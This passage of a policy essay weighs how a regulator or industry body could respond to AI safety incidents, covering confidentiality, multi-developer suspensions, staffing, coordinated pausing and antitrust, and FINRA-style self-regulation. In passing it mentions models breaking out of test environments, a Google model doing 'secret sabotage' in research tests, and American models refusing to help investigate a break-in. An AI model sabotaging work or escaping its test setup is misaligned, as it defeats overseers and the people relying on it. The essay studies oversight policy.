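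A regulator that collected answers from every developer would hold files showing how each one trains its models and which weaknesses nobody has fixed yet. A thief could do more damage with those files than with any one developer's, so the regulator shouldn't collect details it doesn't need. For many questions, B could give a short answer under oath and let inspectors read the supporting records on B's premises. If a weakness was still unfixed, the public version of the answer could wait until the repair was made or a fixed date passed, whichever came first. The senators' letter mentions both confidential business information and the Freedom of Information Act, and an AI statute would have to specify whether confidentiality or disclosure takes priority.

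### Suspending several developers at once

Anthropic described Fable 5 in June as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Its other models and its competitors' models stayed available, so customers could switch to those. An order against several developers with the same fault would also remove many of these alternatives.

Suppose five developers each serve a fifth of all users. If the regulator suspends one, the other four must each take on 25% more users. If it suspends two, the increase is 67%, and if it suspends three, 150%. Few companies have that much spare computing power, so at some point the suspensions would leave some people with no service. Hospitals or utilities that relied on a model might then face new dangers.

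Customers who lose a model without notice have an obvious reason to look for one the US government can't suspend, and some might switch. The five senators reported that the stock price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order, and that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate OpenAI's break-in because American models kept refusing to help. Neither is strong evidence about suspensions, because stock prices rise for many reasons and Hugging Face's trouble was with the American models' safeguards.

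The regulator can avoid most of this by limiting the dangerous activity instead of the whole product. None of the break-ins during Irregular's tests came from a released product, so a halt to unsafeguarded cyber tests would not have affected ordinary users. If the fault is in the products, the regulator can have them fixed one developer at a time, starting where the fault is most dangerous. It can also keep access open for users who provide essential services, much as the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners first. The scale should reserve simultaneous suspensions for a danger so severe that losing the services is clearly the lesser harm.

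### Who would read the answers?

All of this takes staff. Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its present budget, whether it vets models itself or licenses private auditors to do so. An industry-wide review is a smaller task than vetting every release. The NRC ran its program of generic communications with fewer than nine full-time staff in its reactor office, but it could also call on inspectors and engineers who already knew the plants. An AI regulator would have to compete with developers to hire such people.

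Sending questions is much easier than judging the answers. The Forum's issue brief similarly notes that a duty to report incidents doesn't give the government the capacity to respond. A short-staffed regulator should therefore ask fewer questions and read all the replies. Deadlines that protect developers could make the shortage worse, since B might send the regulator more documents than it can read and wait for the temporary limit to lapse. The 60 days should start only when B has answered each question directly and provided an index of any attachments.

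Sexton also worries that the White House could use its authority over releases for reasons other than safety, and wants any decision to block a model to be limited in time and reversible where possible. Published criteria, short time limits and an appeal to somebody outside the agency would help more against such misuse than adding staff.

### Could the industry do it voluntarily?

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a voluntary system in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the others, which pause related work too. The developers study the danger, put precautions in place and resume when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the system, which rely on public pressure alone, an agreement among the developers, a single auditor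 that they all hire, or a law.

Coordinated pausing is faster than a review, but it starts with something close to a temporary limit and leaves out the review's questions. That is reasonable if the danger is extreme and every developer's next model will probably pose it. For many faults, though, it would stop companies whose models don't have the fault. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, for example, one Google model did nearly all the secret sabotage.

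An agreement to pause may also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products or slow their development, and good intentions aren't a sure defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A pause among AI developers would differ in being temporary and responding to a specific test result, but a company's lawyers might still hesitate when speed mattered. A developer can lawfully decide to pause by itself, at the risk of losing customers to those that don't. A legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying an order rather than making an agreement with each other.

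The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement avoids most of the antitrust trouble by covering information rather than production. The Forum's member companies signed it in March 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI then piloted it. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the companies exchange information about threats from people trying to attack or steal models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to test their models or look for gaps in their own systems.

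This could deliver the notice at the bottom of the scale quickly. A developer that found an open connection in its test environment could warn the other five in confidence before it was ready to publish. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. But the agreement is voluntary, and a warning doesn't oblige the recipient to check anything or tell anyone what it found. The pilot also didn't include xAI, any Chinese developer, or suppliers such as Irregular. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports had not been enough, and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

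In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing. CNN traced them to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Hassabis had suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk proposed going further by letting rival companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test one another's models before release.

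Unlike the Forum, such a body could run the same test on every member's model after an incident at one of them. It would also have technical staff that a new government office might struggle to hire. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. Someone also has to set standards for measurement, tell the people affected about failed tests and require repairs.

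FINRA can do this because US law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't do business with the public. An AI standards body without a similar law would have to rely on embarrassing developers into complying, and a developer could leave once the questions became inconvenient. INPO avoids this problem partly because the NRC backs it and can close a plant. An AI body could likewise handle the notices, questions and tests for a regulator that kept the power to compel answers and impose limits, as long as the companies under review didn't choose which faults it looked for.
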